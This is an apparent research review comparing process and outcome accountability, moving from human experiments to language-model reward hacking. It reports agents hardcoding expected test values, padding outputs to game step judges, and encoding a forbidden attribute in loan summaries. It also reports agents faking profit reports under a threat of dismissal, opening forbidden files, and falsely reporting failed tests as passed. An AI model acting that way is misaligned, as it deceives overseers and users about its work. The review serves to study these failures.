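People can be held accountable for their results (outcome accountability) or for how they reached them (process accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that mostly favour process accountability. People who expected to explain their method searched for information more thoroughly and were less likely to keep putting resources into a failing project. In a 1996 experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, they also gave better-calibrated probabilities, so events they called 70%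 likely happened closer to 70% of the time. A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock drew similar conclusions. One explanation is that outcome accountability adds stress without giving people any guidance on how to get good results.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these comparisons were fair. People who had to explain their method usually didn't know which methods the evaluator preferred, so their safest course was to think hard and consider several sides. People who answered for results often knew exactly what standard they had to meet. The process groups usually also expected an interview about their thinking, while some of the outcome groups got only a bonus.

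Employees generally know which methods their managers like, so process accountability may encourage them to follow the accepted procedure even when it works badly, and to cite it in their defence when things go wrong. Some may only pretend to follow it, which sceptics call "cosmetic compliance". For example, a school might claim to use the recommended teaching methods while changing nothing in the classroom.

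In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. In his view, the kind that does makes people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. That would be hard to arrange for a model in training, because over thousands of scored attempts the model gradually learns what the judge rewards.

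Later experiments have weakened the case for process accountability further. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability improved judgement on fairly simple tasks but not on more complex ones. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), participants learned to estimate how toxic invented bugs were from features such as leg length. On random trials, some had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. This made them less confident on those trials but did not change their accuracy.

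Outcome accountability may even have the advantage over longer periods. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) found that it had long-term benefits in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people.

### Risking other people's money

All of those experiments measured the quality of judgement. The nearest human evidence on gaming comes from *Masters of the universe* (Pitesa and Thau, 2013), which studied investment decisions where one person could gain from risks that fell on others. Across three studies, people made fewer self-serving decisions when they had to answer for how they made them. According to Big Think, participants in the role of a boss invested an average of €14.62 of other people's money when they expected to be judged on the outcome, and €5.08 when they expected to describe how they had decided.

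That is a big difference, but taking such risks isn't cheating. Economists call the situation moral hazard, and *Perilous and Unaccountable* (Brady, Kakkar and Sivanathan) points out that a fund manager who gambles with a client's money may not be breaking any rule. Having to explain a decision seems to restrain selfishness that the rules allow, but we can't tell from these studies whether it also restrains lying. It may not, because someone willing to invent a sale can also invent an account of how she made it.

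Research on workplaces gives no clear answer either. *The creation of an unethical work environment*, a review of management by results, links that approach to unethical behaviour in general but finds mixed evidence on specific systems. An organisation's ethical climate probably mattered more.

Managers' beliefs are poor evidence of whether people game process accountability or outcome accountability more. Many managers assume that results are harder to fake than methods, but Patil and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which American managers' preferences depended on whom they distrusted. After learning that teachers had secretly adjusted test scores, liberals tended to blame the targets and favour process accountability, while conservatives tended to blame the teachers and want stricter targets. When company managers had manipulated figures on minority hiring, the two groups swapped positions.

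### Scoring each step

Developers can train a language model to judge another model's work step by step. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe how such a "process reward model" scores step i of a solution:

rᵢ = R(p, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).

Here p is the problem and s₁ to sᵢ are the steps up to and including the current one. The judge receives all of these but no later steps.

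To build such a judge, researchers need many solutions with a label on each step. People can label the steps by hand, as they did for *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023. It takes less human time to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and label that step by how often the model reaches the right answer, but these labels depend on outcomes.

The 2022 and 2023 studies that popularized step-by-step feedback used much weaker models than today's. Liu and colleagues later concluded that step-by-step judges are often the better choice for picking the best of several solutions, but that their advantage in training is less clear and their noisier scores can lead to severe reward hacking. DeepSeek listed step-by-step judges among its unsuccessful attempts when it described its R1 model in 2025.

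The difference makes sense because training can teach a model to exploit any mistake the judge makes repeatedly, while the model learns nothing from having one of its answers chosen.

### When extra steps pay

Some of the gaming comes from how developers combine the step scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps, which are often discounted. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame this sum for much of the gaming of step-by-step judges and replace it with a minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and any later steps get zero.

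Suppose a model is asked whether 1900 was a leap year. A good answer has three steps: 1900 is divisible by 4, it is a century year not divisible by 400, and so it wasn't a leap year. The model can also add harmless remarks, such as "We need to recall the rule for leap years", which the judge scores at 0.9 each. The scores in this table are invented.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
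| Correct, three steps | 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| The same with four harmless remarks | 0.9 four times, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| Five harmless remarks, then a wrong conclusion | 0.9 five times, then −0.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Five harmless remarks and no conclusion | 0.9 five times | 4.5 | 0.9 |

Under the sum, padding nearly triples the reward for the correct answer, and a padded wrong answer scores higher than a short correct one. When the minimum is used instead, padding adds no reward and the wrong answer scores lowest.

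Under the sum, the six steps in the wrong answer get credits of 4.0, 3.1, 2.2, 1.3, 0.4 and −0.5. Before any comparison with other answers, this encourages all five remarks and discourages only the attempt to answer. Cheng and colleagues saw a real model write more and more preparatory thinking and stop solving the problem. Under the minimum, all six steps get −0.5, so the whole answer becomes less likely.

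The table's last row is also a problem for the minimum rule. An answer with no conclusion contains no bad step, so it gets the highest minimum.

### Gaming, only later

Cheng and colleagues trained models on about 8,000 maths problems with different rewards. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores after training come from the best version saved during training, except in the second row.

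| Training reward | Average score on five maths benchmarks | During training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% | |
| Step scores, summed | About 30% at step 80 | Collapsed at step 25 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% | Gaming appeared at step 270 |
| Right or wrong final answer | 48.3% | Stable |
| Step scores, minimum, plus a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | Stable |

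The minimum rule delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. In every experiment that relied on step scores alone, the model eventually raised its step scores while its answers got worse. It wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The judge scored these outputs highly because it evaluated one step at a time, so the lack of a later solution didn't affect the score.

This is one of the few experiments that compare process feedback directly with pass-fail feedback, though it used them as training rewards, not as messages in a loop. The pass-fail reward prevented gaming better. But the tasks were maths problems with known answers, where the final answer is a very good measure of success. However, models that received step scores needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

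Checking the final answer on just 800 of the problems was enough to keep training stable. The apparent gain in accuracy from combining the two rewards is less certain, because it came mostly from one benchmark. On the other four, all three successful methods averaged between 45% and 46%. But the combination also came out two to four points ahead with two other starting models.

Even the combined reward could fail. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with another model, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker still accepted. Training collapsed within five updates. The step-by-step judge also failed to detect the repetition, because its training examples contained nothing like it.

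A model can also exploit the definition of a step. In one version of the method, the calculation penalised answers with more steps, so the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step, leaving the judge no separate steps to assess.

### Rewards for good habits

Developers can also use fixed rules, instead of a trained judge, to reward behaviour that usually goes with good work. Two Stanford students tried this in a small 2026 experiment on code repair. A language model wrote the code, while a tiny controller chose what to do next from eight actions, such as editing the program, running the tests or stopping. The students trained only the controller, which had up to 20 steps per program and earned 1 point if it stopped with all the visible tests passing.

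In one condition, the students added eight small rewards and penalties to encourage careful checking. For example, the controller earned 0.02 for the first test run after an edit, 0.05 for each failing test it fixed, 0.05 for adding a valid test, and another 0.10 if the new test caught a bug. It lost 0.05 for stopping without testing.

With these extra rewards, the controllers passed none of the 29 held-out problems in any of five training runs. They passed about 74% with the 1-point reward alone and about 78% with a penalty for wasted computation. Compared with the controllers given that penalty, those given the extra rewards ran tests in 31% of their steps instead of 8%, and chose to stop in 4% instead of 19%. Their attempts grew from about 5 steps to more than 14.

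Four of the five controllers had passed at least 80% of a smaller set of problems early in training, before they learned to collect the bonuses. The size of the bonuses helps explain this change. A controller that left a bug in place could earn 0.15 for each new test that caught it, so seven such tests would earn 1.05, slightly more than a successful repair, before small penalties for repetition. It would have earned even more by collecting bonuses first and then repairing the code before stopping, but the controllers didn't learn to do that. The complete collapse may therefore reflect their limited ability to learn as well as the reward.

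The students' original rule rewarded every test run after an edit. They had already closed that loophole by rewarding only the first run, but the controllers still collapsed.

The experiment tested one set of bonuses on a controller with fewer than 7,000 parameters, so it is weak evidence of how often large models would do the same. The students warn against concluding that detailed step rewards always fail, and point to other methods that reward good steps only if the attempt succeeds. Those methods would have given no reward for the endless testing here. Still, the controllers' behaviour looks a lot like cosmetic compliance. Running tests is useful when a programmer acts on the results, but the rule also rewarded controllers that didn't.

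### Approving a step before seeing its results

An agent can also use an early step to make a later one easier to game. The managers Jensen describes did this when they negotiated easy budgets and then met them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method meant to remove this incentive, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each step so as to maximise

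rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T,

the reward for that step plus all later rewards, up to the last step T. With MONA, it maximises only

rₜ + aₜ,

where aₜ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer has to judge whether the step looks like a good idea without seeing what actually comes of it. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer can recognise as sensible.

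The researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It was rewarded for tests that were valid and correct, but not for covering the difficult cases. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. For the leap-year function, this would be like testing 2023 and 2024 but not 1900. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on high-quality tests it never saw.

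Both versions received exactly the same reward for each step. They differed only in whether the reward for the code also influenced the model's choice of tests. Feedback on the tests alone was therefore not enough to prevent gaming, as long as the model could also gain later from making them easy. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, which may have affected what it learned.)

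In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to accept the application. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

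The last setting was a simple simulation in which an agent had to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. An agent with ordinary training used a block to obstruct the camera so that it could score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan task, a second model with fixed weights made a decision from each summary, and the outcome of that decision became the summary's approval score. The agent went back to hinting at nationality. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues rule out several automatic methods that label steps by what happens afterwards, even though these are among the cheapest ways of getting process feedback.

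MONA also limits performance, because an agent can't learn a good strategy if its overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which beat a champion helped by a move that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer who had to approve each move would probably have discouraged it. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and saw it as preparation for AI whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

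MONA also does not prevent gaming that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still have written the expected answers directly into its code. A special case for 1900 is this kind of gaming, so MONA would help only if the overseer noticed it and marked it down.

### Is the judge better than the test?

Process feedback should reduce gaming only if the judge is better at identifying good steps than the outcome measure is at identifying good results. On maths problems with an answer key, the key was more accurate than the judge, and models learned to game the judge instead. In the test-writing task, the outcome measure was poor because the agent had written it, so even an incomplete judgement of the tests was more useful.

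To be safe to train against, a judge also has to be reliable on the steps an agent would try in order to score well, which can be very different from ordinary ones. The judge that Cheng and colleagues trained gave high marks to "Happy Birthday," even though it had narrowly beaten the previous best score on a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution.

An agent with fixed weights has far fewer chances to find a judge's weaknesses, so process feedback may be harder to game in a loop than in training. None of the experiments on models in this section tested this, because they all changed the weights of the system that chose the steps. Comments can also make honest work easier when the judge can identify what a good answer requires, as they did on the specialist-knowledge benchmark.

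Developers can use a judge and tests together. Suppose a set of tests lets through 10% of gamed programs and a judge who reads the code lets through 20%. Replacing the tests with the judge would let more through, but requiring both to approve would let through only 2% if their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes could plausibly be unrelated for some kinds of gaming, because a reader can easily spot a special case written to satisfy the tests, and the tests can catch a bug in code that reads well. But if the test for 1900 is wrong, requiring both would also reject the correct function, unless the judge could overrule the test.

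## Does the human near-miss pattern carry over to language models?

Students with a goal of nine words lied most often when they had eight. If agents behave the same way, they will cheat most often when honest work falls just short of the pass mark, as when the correct leap-year function passes nine tests out of ten. No published study seems to have varied only how close an agent is to passing and measured how often it cheats.

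One reason to doubt that the pattern carries over is that an agent in a loop can usually try again, whereas a student who had eight words when the minute ended could only admit failure or lie. A result of nine out of ten also gives the agent a good reason to keep working honestly.

### Four human causes

Money alone can't explain the near-miss pattern. A bonus is worth as much to a student who has made two words as to one who has made eight. In the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, students with a paid goal also didn't lie significantly more than those with an unpaid one.

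An agent with fixed weights collects no bonus, but its training or its prompt might have a similar effect. Training with a binary reward reinforces whatever turned a fail into a pass, so a model may have learned to get the last test to pass by any means. A prompt can also attach a consequence to missing the threshold. To test the effect of training, researchers could train copies of one model, some with a binary reward and others with partial credit, then compare how often each cheats when it has passed nine of ten tests and when it has passed only three. To test the effect of the prompt, they could change only the consequence it states.

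*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a consequence of this kind. An agent calculated a company's annual results and reported them to the board, and was told that it would be dismissed after consecutive losses. Four models did this five times each. None faked a report for the first two years, which were profitable, but they reported false profits in 7, 10 and 14 of the 20 runs for the three loss-making years that followed. The prompt also made clear that there might be nobody checking. The study didn't compare small losses with large ones, so we can't tell whether the models were more likely to fake a profit when the loss was narrow.

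A threat doesn't always have this effect. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small coding tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. The three models that cheated at all in the main experiment did so at a rate of 68% without pressure and 67% under a threat of shutdown.

A second cause is that people find small lies easier to justify. A model could have learned the same excuses from human text, or its safety training might have made it refuse blatant acts more reliably than minor ones. Ozer and Nti also gave models written dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, and in half the cases told them to assume human impulses such as stress. Three models took the shortcut at least once under this instruction. Their shortcut answers contained an average of 3.2 kinds of excuse that criminologists have catalogued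 in offenders, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. The models played down the harm in 44% of these shortcut answers. Qwen justified skipping a failing test with "It's one rare edge case. I'll fix it later."

But the models had been told to answer as a stressed human, and when they answered as themselves they chose the shortcut in only 1 of 700 dilemmas. So models can produce the excuses people make for small lies, but this doesn't mean they cheat more when the lie is small. Testing this would require varying how many results an agent must fake while keeping each one equally easy to fake. The coding tasks didn't vary that number, because a correct program always passed four out of five tests. Every agent faced a near miss, so there was no group further from passing to compare with.

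The third cause is the vivid thought of having almost succeeded. A model might reproduce the human reaction to a near miss without imagining anything. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a model needs some grasp of how people react to events in order to predict human writing. Developers then train it to play an assistant, and in situations they didn't plan for, it may fall back on those human reactions. To test this, researchers could keep the program and the available cheat the same and vary only whether the feedback shows how close the agent came to succeeding.

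The last cause is a sense of unfair treatment. Ozer and Nti borrowed strain theory, a theory of crime which predicts that blocked goals and harsh treatment lead to offending, especially when people see them as unjust. In an exploratory analysis, repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86% in the same three models. The planned analysis, which pooled this kind of pressure with the shutdown threat, did not find a significant effect after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.093).

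Unfairness is only one possible explanation for that increase. Failure alone might cause it, or a model might treat criticism as an instruction to try something different. To test the unfairness explanation, researchers could give all agents the same failures but tell only half that the supervisor knows the test is wrong and refuses to fix it.

Ozer and Nti later added one sentence to the prompt, telling the models that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models then cheated in any of 280 runs, half of which still included the repeated failure. So the faulty test alone was not enough to make these agents cheat, although the added sentence may also have made their situation fairer.

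### One wrong value or two conflicting tests

The result that looks most like a near-miss effect comes from Zhong and colleagues' impossible software tasks, where GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with openly conflicting tests. Distance from passing is a poor explanation for this gap, even though one wrong value looks like a nearer miss than two contradictory tests. In the examples the researchers give, a correct program fails one check in both versions, so GPT-5 was about equally close in both if we measure distance by failed checks.

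The two versions differ more in how hard it is to cheat. When the tests contain one wrong value, a model can write a program that returns that value for that input, and OpenAI's models mostly did this. Conflicting tests require a stranger workaround. In one task, a test required the same error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrote a new type of object that counts as equal to any string. GPT-5's higher cheating rate with a single wrong value could therefore mean that it cheats more when the cheat is smaller, or only that it cheats more when cheating is easier.

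It could also mean that GPT-5 sometimes mistook the wrong value for a real requirement that the bug report had left out. The competition problems weakly support this, because their specifications leave less room for misunderstanding. With the strictest instructions, GPT-5 cheated on about three of 103 problems with one altered value and one of 103 with conflicting tests. However, a large gap was hardly possible at rates this low.

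On the small tasks that Ozer and Nti used, agents seldom misunderstood. The researchers had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, judge the reasoning from all 467 cheating runs, including runs by two models added later. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 103 of the runs itself. Both judges found that the agent had recognised the conflict in 97% of the runs, and that it had called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in 34%.

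Even when an agent detects that a test contradicts the specification, the prompt may not make clear which one the user wants it to follow. The original prompt asked for code that followed the specification but also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Kimi K3 explained the conflict clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating runs and asked the team to correct the test, which looks more like a questionable judgement about priorities than an attempt to deceive. Unclear priorities can't fully explain GPT-5's behaviour on the impossible software tasks, because those instructions put the specification first.

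In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided obvious contradictions in their tasks because agents might treat the assignment as broken and try to repair it. The tasks look possible but are hard. In one, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. A checker rejected its designs seven times without indicating how close they were. The agent then wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted designs, but opened them in its next step.

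This is a single case, but it shows that an agent can cheat after rejections that give no sign it was close to succeeding. Phan and colleagues list task difficulty among the influences on cheating that still need study.

### What changes inside a model that keeps failing

Several 2026 studies searched models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, for signs of pressure during repeated failure. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions and found a pattern of activations for each emotion. On coding tasks with impossible requirements, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and faded once the cheat passed the tests.

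Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model runs, which they call steering. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating, and strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced it. Anthropic cautions that these results don't show whether a model feels anything.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for an activation pattern that represents a task going badly. They had three models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. The stories contained no cheating, and the instructions ruled out emotional words. They call the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story "task badness".

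To check their measure of task badness, they showed the models a message saying that a fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the tests had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off after about ten, but did not rise with the number of seconds. They then tracked task badness while agents worked, and steered against it. The steering doses in the table differ between models.

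| Model | Task badness before cheating | Cheating rate before and after steering against it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Rises over about ten turns | 97% to 39% on one impossible task |
| Gemma-4-31B | Rises on an impossible task, but less clearly | 42% to 20% on an impossible task |
| GPT-OSS-20B | High in failing runs, whether or not the agent cheats | 18.7% to 4.0% on problems it could solve honestly |

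In Qwen, runs that ended in cheating began to differ from honest failures about five turns before the cheat. Their task badness fell almost to the level of runs on a solvable task, while it stayed high in runs that kept failing honestly. But no particular level made cheating inevitable, since 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which other runs cheated.

Steering may also exaggerate how much the pattern matters in practice, because the doses were about ten times the natural rise. At the moderate dose in the table, Qwen still recognised that the tests were impossible but kept submitting honest fixes for longer. At twice that dose it stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed. Steering had no effect on Gemma in a *CheatBench* task whose instructions left unclear whether it could open a competitor's file.

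These findings support a link between repeated failure and cheating, which is different from the near-miss pattern. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues cite the word-game experiment as a human parallel, but those students lied most when they had almost succeeded, not when they were doing worst. An agent told "9 of 10" may be less likely to cheat than one told "failed", because the score implies that the task is going fairly well. However, if the agent gets the same score ten times in a row, that might suggest that it is stuck. The researchers suggest that changing how agents are told about failures might help, but nobody seems to have compared task badness under different forms of feedback.

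### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could give agents a set of coding tasks, each with ten tests that the agent can't see. The specification would determine the right answer in all ten cases, and the researchers would keep a hidden list of those answers. In the "near" version of each task, they would replace one test's expected value with an arbitrary wrong one, so a correct program would pass nine tests. In the "far" version, they would replace five, so a correct program would pass only five.

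The expected values would be in a file that the instructions forbid the agent to open, and an agent could cheat by copying them into its program. A program written without cheating would almost never return an arbitrary wrong value by chance, so each one returned would count as a gamed test. Success would also seem possible until the agent opened the file, which avoids the problem that *CheatBench* was designed around.

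Only the message after each submission would differ between the four main conditions.

| Condition | Near version | Far version |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail | "Failed" | "Failed" |
| Pass-fail with distance | "Failed: 9 of 10, and you need 10" | "Failed: 5 of 10, and you need 10" |
| Score with no cut-off | "Score: 9 of 10" | "Score: 5 of 10" |
| Comments on the process | Comments on each step, with no result | Comments on each step, with no result |

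Every agent would get the same number of submissions and face equally serious consequences for poor work. Half the agents in each condition would also be told that they could stop at any time and report a problem, and that doing so was acceptable. That would show whether a pass mark still increases gaming when agents have an honest alternative.

The second and third conditions give the agent the same information, so a difference between them would come from the cut-off. The first two have the same cut-off, so a difference between those would come from knowing the distance to it. Comments are harder to compare, because a judge who confirms that the code follows the specification gives the agent information that no score contains. The researchers could add a fifth condition in which the same judge says only whether the work is acceptable.

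The experiment could also separate two of the human causes. If knowing about a near miss tempts agents, they should open the file more often in the near version than in the far one, but only when the message includes the distance. If agents are tempted because the lie is small, the difference should appear after they open the file and see how many values they would have to fake. Agents in the near version should then copy values more often, even if the only message was "failed".

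The rate of gaming would be the share of runs with at least one gamed test, and the size would be the number of gamed tests in a run. Size could differ only in the far version, since the near version has just one wrong value to copy. Agents might fake all five values or none with a pass mark, while some might fake two with a score.

The instructions would need a pilot test. If they are vague about whether the tests or the specification takes priority, some of the measured gaming will be honest confusion. If they are too explicit, there may be no gaming to measure, as in the 280 runs without any cheating. The choice of model matters too. In the original experiment by Ozer and Nti, two Claude models never cheated in 240 runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs, so neither company's models could be used to test whether one message led to more cheating than another.

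### How many runs it would take

The effect could be small. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions instead of one, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. The number of independent runs they need in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

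where p₁ and p₂ are the two cheating rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 0.33 and 0.38, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2211 + 0.2356) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,430.

The table applies the formula to other differences.

| Cheating rates to tell apart | Example | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 54% and 76% | GPT-5 with conflicting tests and with one wrong value | 70 |
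| 68% and 86% | Three models without pressure and after repeated failure | 82 |
| 33% and 38% | One submission and several | 1,430 |
| 0.4% and 0.8% | Halving a rate as low as GPT-6.2 Astra's | 5,840 |

With 1,430 runs for each of the four messages, the experiment would take 5,720 runs, split evenly between near and far tasks and between agents with and without a way to stop. That would be enough to compare the messages overall, but not to test whether a near miss matters more under a pass mark than under a score. Suppose the cheating rate is 38% for agents that narrowly miss a pass mark, and 33% for those that miss it by a lot and for both groups given a score. Detecting that pattern would take about 2,820 runs in each of these four groups, because the estimate depends on four uncertain rates instead of two.

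Cost needn't be an obstacle if the tasks are small. Ozer and Nti's 600 planned runs cost $14.23, and at that price 5,720 runs would cost about $136. A loop with many submissions would cost more, as would some models.

The runs also have to be independent, which repeated runs of the same task are not. In the steering experiments, Qwen cheated in 97% of unsteered runs on one impossible task and 41% on another, so the researchers would learn little about other tasks from 1,430 runs of a single one. They would need many tasks and should use each in every condition, so that they can compare the messages task by task.
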